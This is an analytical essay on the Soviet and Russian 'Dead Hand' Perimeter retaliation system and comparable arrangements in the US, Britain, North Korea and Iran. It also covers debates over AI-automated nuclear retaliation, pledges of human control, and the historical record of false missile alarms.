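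The silo-based command missile had its own flight tests at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, between 1979 and 1986. Six of its seven launches succeeded and one partly succeeded. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, before the tests ended. Seven flights are a small sample, but they suggest that the rockets were not the system's weak point. Even if one in seven rockets failed, each independently of the others, at least one of two would work about 98% of the time.

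The 1984 exercise is strong evidence for the last part of the chain, from the radio station to the missile leaving its silo. An outside observer could see both launches, and the interval between them fits a relay. The exercise is much weaker evidence about what happens in the bunker, because the General Staff started the sequence and was alive throughout. No satellite could have shown whether an officer at the radio station made a decision, turned a key on instruction, or watched the equipment do everything.

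### Who or what took the last step

Blair concluded that the system was mostly automatic. He said the small team at the radio station had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was "totally automated". Blair had been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles and had worked at the Pentagon, so he knew how such systems operated, but he depended on informants for the Soviet one. When the article appeared, The Independent reported that other specialists thought the claim unlikely but by no means impossible.

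Khodorkovsky, an exiled Russian businessman who founded the investigative group Dossier Center, names Yarynich as Blair's source. If so, the source disagreed with the reading. Yarynich insisted that command missiles could pass on an order without people, but that the crew in the protected post decided whether to launch them. He wrote a *New York Times* article titled "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". By 2007 Blair was describing Perimeter as a system for "semi-automatic retaliation".

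Yarynich had inside knowledge of the design, and no other witness has explained it in such detail. By the time he spoke to Thompson for *Wired*, though, he said the button might now be a key or some other switch. He wasn't sure, because the system was always being upgraded. He also could not say whether he would have pressed it himself. Thompson suspected that most officers would, with the sensors tripped, the timers running and a checklist in front of them.

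Hoffman agrees with Yarynich that officers decide, and adds that the Soviets had considered a fully automatic machine but thought it crazy. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the rejected machine more precisely. A leader would have activated it at the first signs of an attack, and it would have launched the command missiles unless it received a stop order within a set time. The leader could therefore have cancelled the launch after a false alarm, but retaliation would have gone ahead if he had been killed. The planners abandoned the design because the stop order might not get through. In the system they deployed, by this account, the crew is permitted to act if it hears nothing from Moscow, but no missiles launch unless the crew acts.

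These accounts are consistent but not independent. According to a note to the same chapter, there is almost no public information on Russian command and control, and the chapter's main sources are publications by Blair and Yarynich. Most of the Western literature on the bunker crew may go back to Colonel Yarynich alone.

The BDM interviews are therefore valuable, because they bring in people with different jobs. Four of them discussed the Dead Hand:

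| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, responsible for control systems | Sensors would trigger the command missiles and nobody had to push a button. The system was for use only in a crisis. |
| Katayev, 1993 | Senior adviser in the party's defence industry department | It was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s. People had to switch it on in a crisis, and then sensors would trigger it. |
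| Danilevich, 1992 | General Staff officer and adviser on doctrine to its chiefs | The command missiles existed. The military considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. |
| Surikov, 1993 | Deputy director of TsNIIMash, a leading missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic trigger, but the military turned it down. |

Viktor Surikov and Korobushin contradict each other on whether the Soviet Union had an automatic trigger. Hines, in *Summary of Interview*, credits Surikov with over 30 years of work on missiles, satellites and command systems, so he should have known what the engineers had designed. Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988, had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice. Either Surikov's memory was wrong, or Korobushin told an American that the Soviet Union had a system he had helped to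 stop.

Korobushin may have had a reason to exaggerate. He brought up the Dead Hand when asked about Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 American policy that press reports linked to early attacks on the Soviet leadership. He said the directive "would have been futile" because the missiles would launch even if every leader and command centre were gone. A retired general who still saw the United States as a possible enemy would want Americans to believe this, true or not.

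Katayev's support for Korobushin is weaker evidence than it seems. Hines and colleagues tried to question people alone, so that co-workers would not influence or intimidate them. But they interviewed Korobushin in Katayev's office, with Katayev joining in, and wrote up the conversation from notes. Katayev confirmed the system in his own interview the next year, after he had heard Korobushin's version. His date is also hard to reconcile with Perimeter's entry into service in January 1985, unless he was counting a trial period.

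Danilevich appears to contradict himself within a few minutes. He first described a system in which a massive hit would cause a missile to launch and signal "the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons". The interviewer then remarked that in the American equivalent somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket. Danilevich agreed, and explained that the missile was launched and the signal then went out automatically. He later said that automation was dangerous, that it could cause an accidental nuclear war, and that the idea "was rejected and it was not developed in practice". The simplest reading is that the missile did relay the signal automatically once launched, but that no automatic trigger for launching it was developed. The transcript is unclear at one point, so this reading is not certain.

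He also explained that the General Staff could do without the trigger because it had several command centres that could each send the order, as well as mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy. Planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough for unacceptable damage.

Witnesses could have disagreed honestly, because the Soviet military withheld information from its own people. Korobushin told the interviewers that the Soviet side had never studied limited nuclear strikes, even in theory. When Hines and colleagues told Danilevich of similar denials from the Rocket Forces and the party staff, he described one such plan, with six missiles for Europe and two for the United States. He said the General Staff did not normally include the Rocket Forces in such planning. Korobushin could also have been sincere but uninformed about the rules for using the Dead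 Hand, though he is less likely to have been wrong about the hardware.

### The Belyakov memo

All of these people were recalling events years later. The one document from the time is an internal memo that Oleg Belyakov, the head of the party's defence industry department, wrote in 1985 on how to make the strategic forces more effective. Among other things, he complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". The top command would activate it in a crisis, he added in brackets, "with a notification to the adversary".

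Belyakov ran the department in which Katayev worked and was well placed to know what the Soviet Union had built. He wanted the automatic system, was annoyed not to have it, and had no reason to play down to his colleagues what existed. If a fully automatic Dead Hand had been operating since the early 1980s, Belyakov, as the official in charge of the defence industry, should not have been asking for one in the year Perimeter entered service.

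The memo is stronger evidence of how the system operated than Korobushin's and Katayev's recollections, but it doesn't settle whether the equipment could have run without a crew if ordered to. Podvig now thinks it could have, even in the 1980s, although in 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. Both statements can be true if the engineers provided an automatic mode that the military chose not to use. That would also help explain why Korobushin remembered a working machine while Danilevich and Surikov remembered a rejected one. But nobody has published a document showing that the automatic mode was in use in Soviet times. On the present evidence, Perimeter entered service with people carrying out the last step.

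### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

In late September 2026 the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center published a joint investigation of Object 1335, a command post deep inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), its reporters got their evidence by copying more than two million military procurement documents from a public Russian database over many months in 2024. They used scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus to get round attempts to restrict access.

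The documents describe a building project for which the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers between 2018 and 2024. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) adds that the complex has at least 24 underground chambers, and that its main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. Contractors also bought mine ventilation systems, earthquake-resistant air conditioning, and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination.

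These purchases don't show what the bunker's computers do, so the reporters relied on former soldiers and on articles by Russian officers. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental duty at Object 1335. In 2025 a Colonel Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation. Khalin also said in a newspaper for missile veterans that Russia's leaders could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automatic mode, the leaders would still have to activate the system, but nobody in the bunker would have to approve the launch.

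Khalin is the best-placed witness to the present system. Khodorkovsky reports that Khalin helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. But Khalin was praising his own project to old comrades when he called its equipment almost perfectly reliable. More importantly, he described only what the equipment can do. A general who built the controls may not know what instructions the leadership has given about using them, and would be unlikely to publish them if he did.

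Danwatch presented this as the reactivation of a system that analysts had thought dormant. Podvig, whom the Dossier Center quotes in its report, replied that the Dead Hand had never been deactivated. His best evidence was a photograph, found by the Dossier Center, of a poster setting out the history of the military unit at Object 1335. The poster dates the first proposals for a command post with "absolute" protection to the late 1970s. In 1981 surveyors found that the mountain's rock let radio waves through unusually well, which a buried antenna needs. Construction began in 1982 and, according to the poster, has continued ever since.

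Earlier public statements also support him. In 2009, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported Thompson's view that the system was still in place, on lower alert. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Rocket Forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was working. According to an Interfax report translated in the blog post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, the news that Perimeter "has been modernized" was already in the headlines in November 2018.

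Podvig is right about the word "reactivated". He grants that the upgrade was significant and probably expanded what the bunker can do, but he sees no sign that its function has changed. It is harder to establish that the function is still the same. If Khalin is correct, Russia has put into service new equipment with an automatic mode, whereas in 1985 Belyakov was complaining that officials were ignoring the idea. An automatic mode may have been technically possible for 40 years, but no published evidence settles whether anyone has decided to use it.

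### What a secret system could deter

The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter when it entered service. Blair's article came out almost nine years later, in October 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Some American officials knew enough by then to confirm parts of the story, but in 2009 Thompson found former senior officials at the White House and the State Department who said they had never heard of Perimeter. James Woolsey, who was running the CIA when Blair's article appeared, told him, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

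The Soviet government hid Perimeter, so the system could not deter American planners who didn't know it existed. Disclosing it would have made a threat to retaliate even after the Soviet leaders were killed more believable. The government did try to convince Washington that retaliation was certain. According to Danilevich, officials from the defence minister down repeated that they would answer even a single American nuclear weapon with their full force. He called these statements propaganda and said that, had such an attack happened, "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do".

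The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. Their silence was therefore not simply the oversight that Kubrick made into a joke. Thompson thought it more interesting that they had also built the system to deter themselves from firing on a doubtful warning. A system with that purpose can work in secret because only its owners need to believe in it.

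American planners may also have suspected that a system like Perimeter existed without being told. The United States had rockets that could broadcast launch orders and had given some commanders advance authority to retaliate, so assuming that the Soviet Union had made no similar arrangements would have been rash. This suspicion could have deterred an attack whether or not Perimeter existed.

Belyakov proposed that Moscow keep the system secret in peacetime, when an enemy would have years to look for the antennas, and reveal it in a crisis, when the threat was needed to deter an attack. But an American president who learned during a confrontation that the Soviet Union had just switched on an automatic system would have had very little time to work out whether it was real. He might also have taken the message as a sign that Moscow was preparing to strike, which could have made waiting look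 more dangerous. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* makes a similar point about high alert, which an adversary can read as willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Russia no longer hides Perimeter. Two days after the Danwatch report, Rodina's *РФ модернизировала советский ядерный контур "Периметр"* (2026) retold the story to Russian readers under a headline about Russia's modernisation of the system. An adversary today knows that Perimeter exists and is unsure only whether a crew or a machine takes the last step, which hardly matters for deterrence. A crew that would obey its checklist half the time already makes retaliation far more likely than the roughly 9% needed for deterrence in the two-move game. Replacing the crew with a machine would add little to deterrence, but it would matter in a false alarm, when a crew might not launch.

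Russian commanders have not treated the system as a complete answer to decapitation either. Viktor Yesin, who led the Rocket Forces' main staff in the 1990s, warned in 2018 that new American missiles in Europe could make Perimeter ineffective and force Russia to adopt a first-strike doctrine. The one recent threat that alluded to the system did not produce caution. Former president Dmitry Medvedev mentioned the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025, and on 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response.

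## How other states provide for retaliation after losing their leaders

By 1962, the United States had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, twelve years before Soviet engineers began developing Perimeter. The United States never connected these rockets to sensors. It relied instead on people likely to survive an attack, and gave them the orders and equipment to respond. Britain does the same with its submarine commanders.

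### American orders, aircraft and rockets

Under Eisenhower's pre-delegation orders, a commander had to judge from the reports he had whether an attack was real, how large it was, and whether the president could be reached. Little besides his judgement could prevent a mistake. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the White House.

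According to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2012, standing US instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or left him missing. They applied even to a conventional or accidental attack. If the Soviet Union attacked, China could expect the same punishment whether or not it joined in, so the threat gave it no reason to stay out. In October 1968, President Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

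By the mid-1960s American leaders also worried that an attack might leave the missiles intact but kill everyone able to launch them. In 1967 the Air Force introduced the Airborne Launch Control System, which lets a crew in an aircraft launch Minuteman missiles from their silos by radio. The crew now flies on the Navy's E-6B Mercury and is on alert around the clock. It acts on an emergency action message, an order in a fixed format with cryptographic codes that let the crew verify that an authorized person sent it. The codes protect against a forged order or a rogue officer, but not against a genuine order from a president who believes a false warning, because the crew checks only who sent the order.

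The rockets, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, were a backup for sending the order. The first were at three sites in Nebraska. From 1967 the Air Force replaced them with Minuteman II missiles in Missouri that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead, and it eventually had ten. A launch crew or the staff of the airborne command post could record a voice message of up to 90 seconds, which the rocket would broadcast to bombers and missile crews for up to half an hour. In a 1974 test, a station in Hawaii received one message for 22 minutes and another for 14.

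Someone therefore had to decide to send the order, and the crews who heard it had to check it and carry it out. With Perimeter, people still decide whether to send the order, but crews no longer have to check it or carry it out, at least for missiles in silos. The Air Force shut the American system down in 1991, as satellites replaced it.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's ballistic missile submarines. The letters stay sealed on board and contain orders for the commander to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister is said to have four options: order retaliation, order no retaliation, place the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia, or leave the decision to the commander.

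A submarine commander may open the prime minister's letter only if both the prime minister and a designated deputy are dead. While submerged, the commander has to infer this mostly from the absence of communications. Under the procedure in force in 1983, the commander first opened a letter from the head of the fleet if Britain had evidently suffered a nuclear attack or if all naval communications from the country had stopped for four hours. That letter set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's. Commanders today reportedly monitor several kinds of signal and give particular weight to whether they can still receive BBC Radio 4.

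Silence is poor evidence of an attack, but a submarine on patrol is hard to find, so the commander can wait for days and listen on other channels with little risk of losing the missiles. That time is the main protection against a mistake. But because the letters have to work after London has been destroyed, a submarine must be able to fire without help from London, so a crew that wrongly concluded the government was dead could also fire.

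The secrecy of the letters largely solves the moral problem that troubled Kavka. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be wrong can order the commander not to fire without weakening the deterrent, because the enemy can't read the letter. Officials destroy the old letters unopened once a new prime minister's letters replace them, so an enemy can't learn from past ones either. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said in a 2008 BBC documentary that he would have given the order to fire if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself.

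An enemy has to guess how likely retaliation is, and even a low estimate can be enough to deter it. If it thought that one prime minister in four would order retaliation and that half of all commanders would obey, it would put the chance of retaliation at 12.5%, which is above the roughly 9% needed in the two-move game.

### North Korea's law and constitution

North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces in September 2022 that looks much more like a dead hand. Davenport (2022) reports in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that the law confirmed that only the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, can decide to use nuclear weapons. But for the first time it also provided for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces places the command and control system "in danger".

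North Korea aimed the clause at South Korea and the United States. South Korea's "Kill Chain" strategy, which Kim named in his speech about the law, calls for strikes on the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if an attack from the North appears imminent. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy* that the clause implies that killing Kim, or cutting him off from his forces by bombing or cyberattack, would not prevent nuclear retaliation. Unlike the Soviet government in 1985, North Korea announced its arrangement at once.

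In May 2026 many news reports went further. The News International (2026) reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require a nuclear strike if a foreign adversary assassinated Kim. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* made a similar claim, citing South Korea's intelligence service, and quoted wording from a "revised Article 3".

The constitution contains no such article. In the Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*, Article 3 defines who is a citizen. The sentence quoted by IBTimes UK matches the 2022 law, whose own Article 3 deals with nuclear command. The reporters, or their sources, had probably mixed up the two documents. The constitution deals with nuclear command in Article 89, which the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) translates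 next to the older text:

| Text | Who commands the nuclear forces | What happens if Kim is cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | Kim, as supreme commander of the army | No automatic strike |
| 2022 law, Article 3 | Kim, as head of the State Affairs Commission | An automatic strike under a plan decided in advance |
| 2023 constitution, Article 103 | Kim commands all armed forces, with no separate mention of nuclear weapons | Nothing stated |
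| 2026 constitution, Article 89 | Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission | Nothing automatic, but Kim "may" delegate authority to use nuclear weapons |

The State Affairs Commission is North Korea's top policymaking body. Any delegated authority would go to the state nuclear command organisation, whose members Kim appoints. Requiring the chairman to delegate would be closer to a dead hand than allowing him to do so. The Institute for the Study of War writes at one point that the chairman "should" delegate, but its own translation of the article uses "may", as does 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), an analysis on a website that specialises in North Korea.

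These readings at first relied on a version of the text released by the South Korean government in May. North Korea put the constitution back online in November, after more than two years. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, found that the official text confirmed the changes already reported, and Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, also lists greater authority over the nuclear forces among the main changes. Neither mentions an automatic strike. 38 North's July analysis, *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), likewise traces the possibility of automatic use to the 2022 law.

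North Korea's threat of an automatic strike is real, but it was more than three years old when the headlines appeared, and it is part of an ordinary law. Its legal status may matter little in practice. Davenport points out that the country's legislature is largely symbolic and that its laws are unlikely to constrain the government if it wants to change course.

### A machine or a standing order

The word "automatically" could describe equipment like Perimeter's, or it could describe soldiers carrying out an order that Kim gave while he was alive. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) favours the second reading. Its authors had just finished a study of five ways in which Kim could arrange for nuclear weapons to be used if he could no longer give the order:

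- In an automatic model, Kim prepares or records an order in advance and passes it to commanders when he fears that an attack is about to remove him.
- In a devolution model, authority passes to a named successor.
- In a delegation model, Kim decides to use nuclear weapons and leaves the military some discretion over how.
- In a pre-delegation model, the military receives conditional authority in case it loses contact with Kim.
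- In a hybrid model, only some units, probably those with short-range weapons, receive such authority.

38 North concluded that North Korea's nuclear law came closest to the automatic model. The retaliatory strike has to follow a plan "decided in advance", and nothing in the text suggests that a successor would review it. But the law also requires the nuclear command organisation to assist Kim from the decision to its execution, which implies that people carry out the strike.

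Panda also doubted that North Korea had a technical system. In *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, a Reuters analysis carried by The Business Standard, he expected the country to rely on organisational steps. For instance, a senior party official might release the weapons by confirming that Kim had been killed.

Lee Sangkyu, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, argues in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, that the clause probably describes an arrangement similar to Perimeter and that interpreting it as delegation may go too far. His comparison assumes that Perimeter launches by itself once the leadership is attacked, whereas the Soviet evidence suggests that a crew makes the last decision. Lee also notes that North Korea's early-warning system is weak, and he expects the country to build something like Perimeter only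 in the long term, as its technology allows.

North Korea's system is more likely a standing order than a machine. A machine would need sensors that could recognise an attack and a protected way to send the launch order, and none of these analysts reports evidence of either. The new power to delegate also fits a system that relies on people, since Kim would need it less if a machine could already act for him. Still, a machine could exist without outsiders knowing, because North Korea is a very closed country, and outsiders learned about Perimeter only years after it entered service.

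Analysts disagree about how new the delegation is. The Institute for the Study of War calls Article 89 the first mention of delegation in North Korean nuclear command. 38 North thinks that the article very probably just publicises existing plans, and that the 2022 law already contained the authority. The wording of the 2022 law favours the Institute's view, because it says the command organisation only assists Kim. But secret wartime plans could have gone further than the published law, so 38 North may still be right that the plans already existed.

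Officers might not obey a dead leader's order to retaliate, since retaliating would probably get them killed. 38 North raises this doubt about a named successor, who might prefer to survive, but it applies equally to a general holding a recorded order, since the state that would punish him for disobeying may be collapsing. Kim has replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests that he doesn't take their loyalty for granted.

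To deter an attack, Kim Jong Un doesn't need to be sure that his crews would fire after his death. 38 North estimates that North Korea had 60 to 100 nuclear weapons as of July 2026, and an attacker would have to be confident that no crew would fire.

### What could stop a North Korean mistake

The trigger in North Korea's 2022 law is much looser than Perimeter's, which requires both nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff. The law requires only an attack that endangers the command system. The attack could be conventional, the system could still be working, and Kim could still be alive. The published clause also doesn't specify who decides when the danger is great enough.

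This vagueness may deter an enemy from testing the limits, much as Schelling's randomly placed booby traps would, but it also weakens the assurance. In a border clash, South Korea might bomb a radar or a communications mast without intending to attack Kim, and the officers holding his orders could mistake this for the start of a decapitation strike. Other parts of the law increase this risk because, as Davenport explains, they allow nuclear use when a fatal attack on important targets merely appears to be coming.

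Storing warheads apart from missiles is probably the best protection against a mistaken launch in peacetime. 38 North suggests that an automatic model would be combined with tight control of the weapons, perhaps with warheads and missiles kept in different places under separate chains of command. An officer who acted on a false alarm would then have nothing ready to fire. In a crisis, though, Kim could order crews to put the warheads on the missiles, disperse and await instructions, which would remove that protection when a false alarm was most likely.

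A dead hand is supposed to let leaders wait, but 38 North warns that a fragile one could push Kim to launch early. If he doubted that his standing order would survive the first hours of a war, he would have a reason to use his weapons before he lost the ability to command them.

### Iran after the killing of Khamenei

Several of the May reports linked North Korea's constitution to Khamenei's death at the end of February. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea quoted by IBTimes UK, called Iran's experience a wake-up call and said that the North Koreans "must now be terrified". The attack that killed Khamenei came too late to explain the 2022 law. It might help to explain the power to delegate, which North Korea's parliament adopted less than a month after the attack. However, 38 North's view that the constitutional article records older plans makes this less likely.

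Iran's response, though not nuclear, is a rare case of a state retaliating after an enemy killed its leader. Within hours of the first strikes, Iranian forces fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. A temporary council took over the supreme leader's duties the next day. In the first days of the war, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that military units had become largely independent and isolated, and were acting on general instructions given in advance. Iran had spent years preparing for this by spreading command among regional units, a doctrine it calls "mosaic defence".

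Standing instructions and commanders with some freedom to act were enough for Iran to retaliate without Khamenei or an automatic system. It is less clear how much of the retaliation came from isolated units, because many officials survived and could still give orders. Araghchi also had reason to stress the units' independence, both to show that bombing the capital would not end the war and to distance the government from some of the units' targets.

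One of those targets, Oman, shows a danger of decentralisation. Oman had been mediating between Iran and the United States, and after an attack hit it, Araghchi said that the government had not chosen the attack and had told the armed forces to be careful. Unlike a drone that hits the wrong port, a nuclear strike on a mediator could not be put right with an apology. This is one reason nuclear states restrict delegated authority with codes, conditions and separate storage.

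The case also shows that even guaranteed retaliation can fail to deter an attack. Iran had threatened to retaliate if attacked. The United States and Israel attacked anyway, presumably because they thought they could withstand the retaliation, and Iran did hit back. In the inequality from the first section, p was high, but C was too small.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), an article on the website War on the Rocks, the American nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time between the first warning of an attack and its arrival. They warned that a president might soon have too little time to learn of the attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested that the United States might need a system based on artificial intelligence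 that could detect an attack, decide and direct American forces, using responses chosen beforehand.

A 2024 sequel, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, argued that the need had grown. The defence against the charge of handing nuclear war to a computer is that a president would decide in peacetime, with advice and without time pressure, how the country should respond to each kind of attack. On this view, the machine only carries out a human decision, and a calm decision made early may be better than a frightened one made in six minutes.

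Most replies were hostile. Luke O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019), also on War on the Rocks, argued against building any American dead hand. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that year that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated.

Warning times matter, as Lowther and McGiffin argue, but only for a state that wants to fire before the enemy's missiles land. Faster missiles do not make American submarines at sea easier to destroy, and the United States can protect the people who command them without relying on a machine to determine within minutes whether an attack is real.

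Their title is also misleading. Perimeter takes pressure off leaders who are unsure about a warning, because it waits for nuclear explosions. A system built to beat a hypersonic missile would have to automate launch on warning, so it would lose that safety advantage. It would also have to learn from simulations what an attack looks like, since no country has ever launched such an attack.

The proposal would be easier to defend if the system acted only after confirmed explosions and the loss of every lawful successor, because it would have far fewer chances to make a mistake. But this narrower system would do little about short warning times, which were the reason for the proposal.

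### Promises to keep humans in control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration instead promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the assessment of warning data, where Podvig thinks automation is most dangerous. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year.

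China joined in on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House and Chinese government accounts, both leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty. It did not define human control or provide a way to verify it, and it did not bind Russia or North Korea.

Without a definition of human control, the promise may not rule out an automatic dead hand. A prime minister's letter is plainly a human decision, and a commander has to open it and act. North Korea's standing order also begins with a human decision, though the plan leaves little room to reconsider. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that a computer following a president's instructions begins with a human decision too. If human control means only that a person chose the response at some point, even Kahn's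 doomsday machine would qualify, because somebody would have to build it and set the trigger. To exclude a dead hand in automatic mode, the promise would have to require a person to decide after the attack, with the power to refuse.

The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 did not close this gap. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase about AI in general. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

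Even if it were put in writing, Bessent's version would be weaker than the sentence from Lima in one respect, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. This happened in 2003, when Patriot crews approved what their radar indicated.

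## The record of false alarms and what it implies for automatic triggers

American and Soviet warning systems have repeatedly shown missile attacks that were not happening. No nuclear dead hand has ever fired, so these false alarms are the best available evidence of how often one might fire by mistake. The evidence is indirect because warning systems are designed to detect missiles in flight, whereas Perimeter responds to explosions on the ground and silence from the leadership.

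### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, William Odom telephoned his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and woke him with the news that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from ringing the president when Odom, his military assistant, called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, recounted the story in his memoirs as he had heard it from Brzezinski, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes his account alongside declassified documents.

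NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD reached its assessment eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had warned the Air Force of serious problems with NORAD's computers, but the Air Force accepted the system two months before the alarm.

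In June 1980 the culprit was a computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally all zeros, so that they could tell the circuit was working. The failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Podvig reconstructed the alarm of 3 June in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), using official accounts that do not fully agree:

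- **2:25 a.m.** A screen at Strategic Air Command shows two missiles launched from submarines, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later.
- **2:27** The duty controller sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **2:28** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything.
- **2:31** Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **2:37** A screen at the Pentagon's command centre shows 200 missiles from submarines.
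- **2:49** The Pentagon's duty officer raises the conference call to a level that brings in senior commanders.
- **2:51** The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- **2:58** Strategic Air Command ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and officers who compared them with the screens concluded that the screens were wrong. According to a Senate report, every command post was convinced of this before 2:49. The report said the escalation was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig considers far too generous.

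NORAD then restored the same computer configuration to try to reproduce the error. On 6 June the computers showed false missiles again, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews back to their aircraft. Ending the alert took 17 minutes, 13 of them after the conference call had closed. In testimony to Congress, the GAO (1985) blamed lax test procedures as well as the chip.

### Soviet and Russian alarms

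On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and, a few minutes later, several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw no launch in the satellite's visual picture and reported a false alarm. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real attack would not begin with a handful of missiles. He also doubted the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Investigators reportedly found that its software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

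Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) thinks they exaggerate the danger. The alarm had apparently already travelled automatically to the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly, and officers at several levels above Petrov could have recognised it as false. Even if they had all believed it, the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig makes a strong case about the procedure, but he has to assume that frightened leaders would have followed it.

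On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site, and Norway's advance notice had probably not reached the radar's operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with military leaders. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin was given a demonstration of the briefcase a day after the launch. Even in Yeltsin's version, nobody issued a preliminary command.

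Soviet crews also produced alarms by breaking the rules. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the main computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer sent a warning of a missile attack from China to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, another computer processed the practice trajectory of an American missile as a real one.

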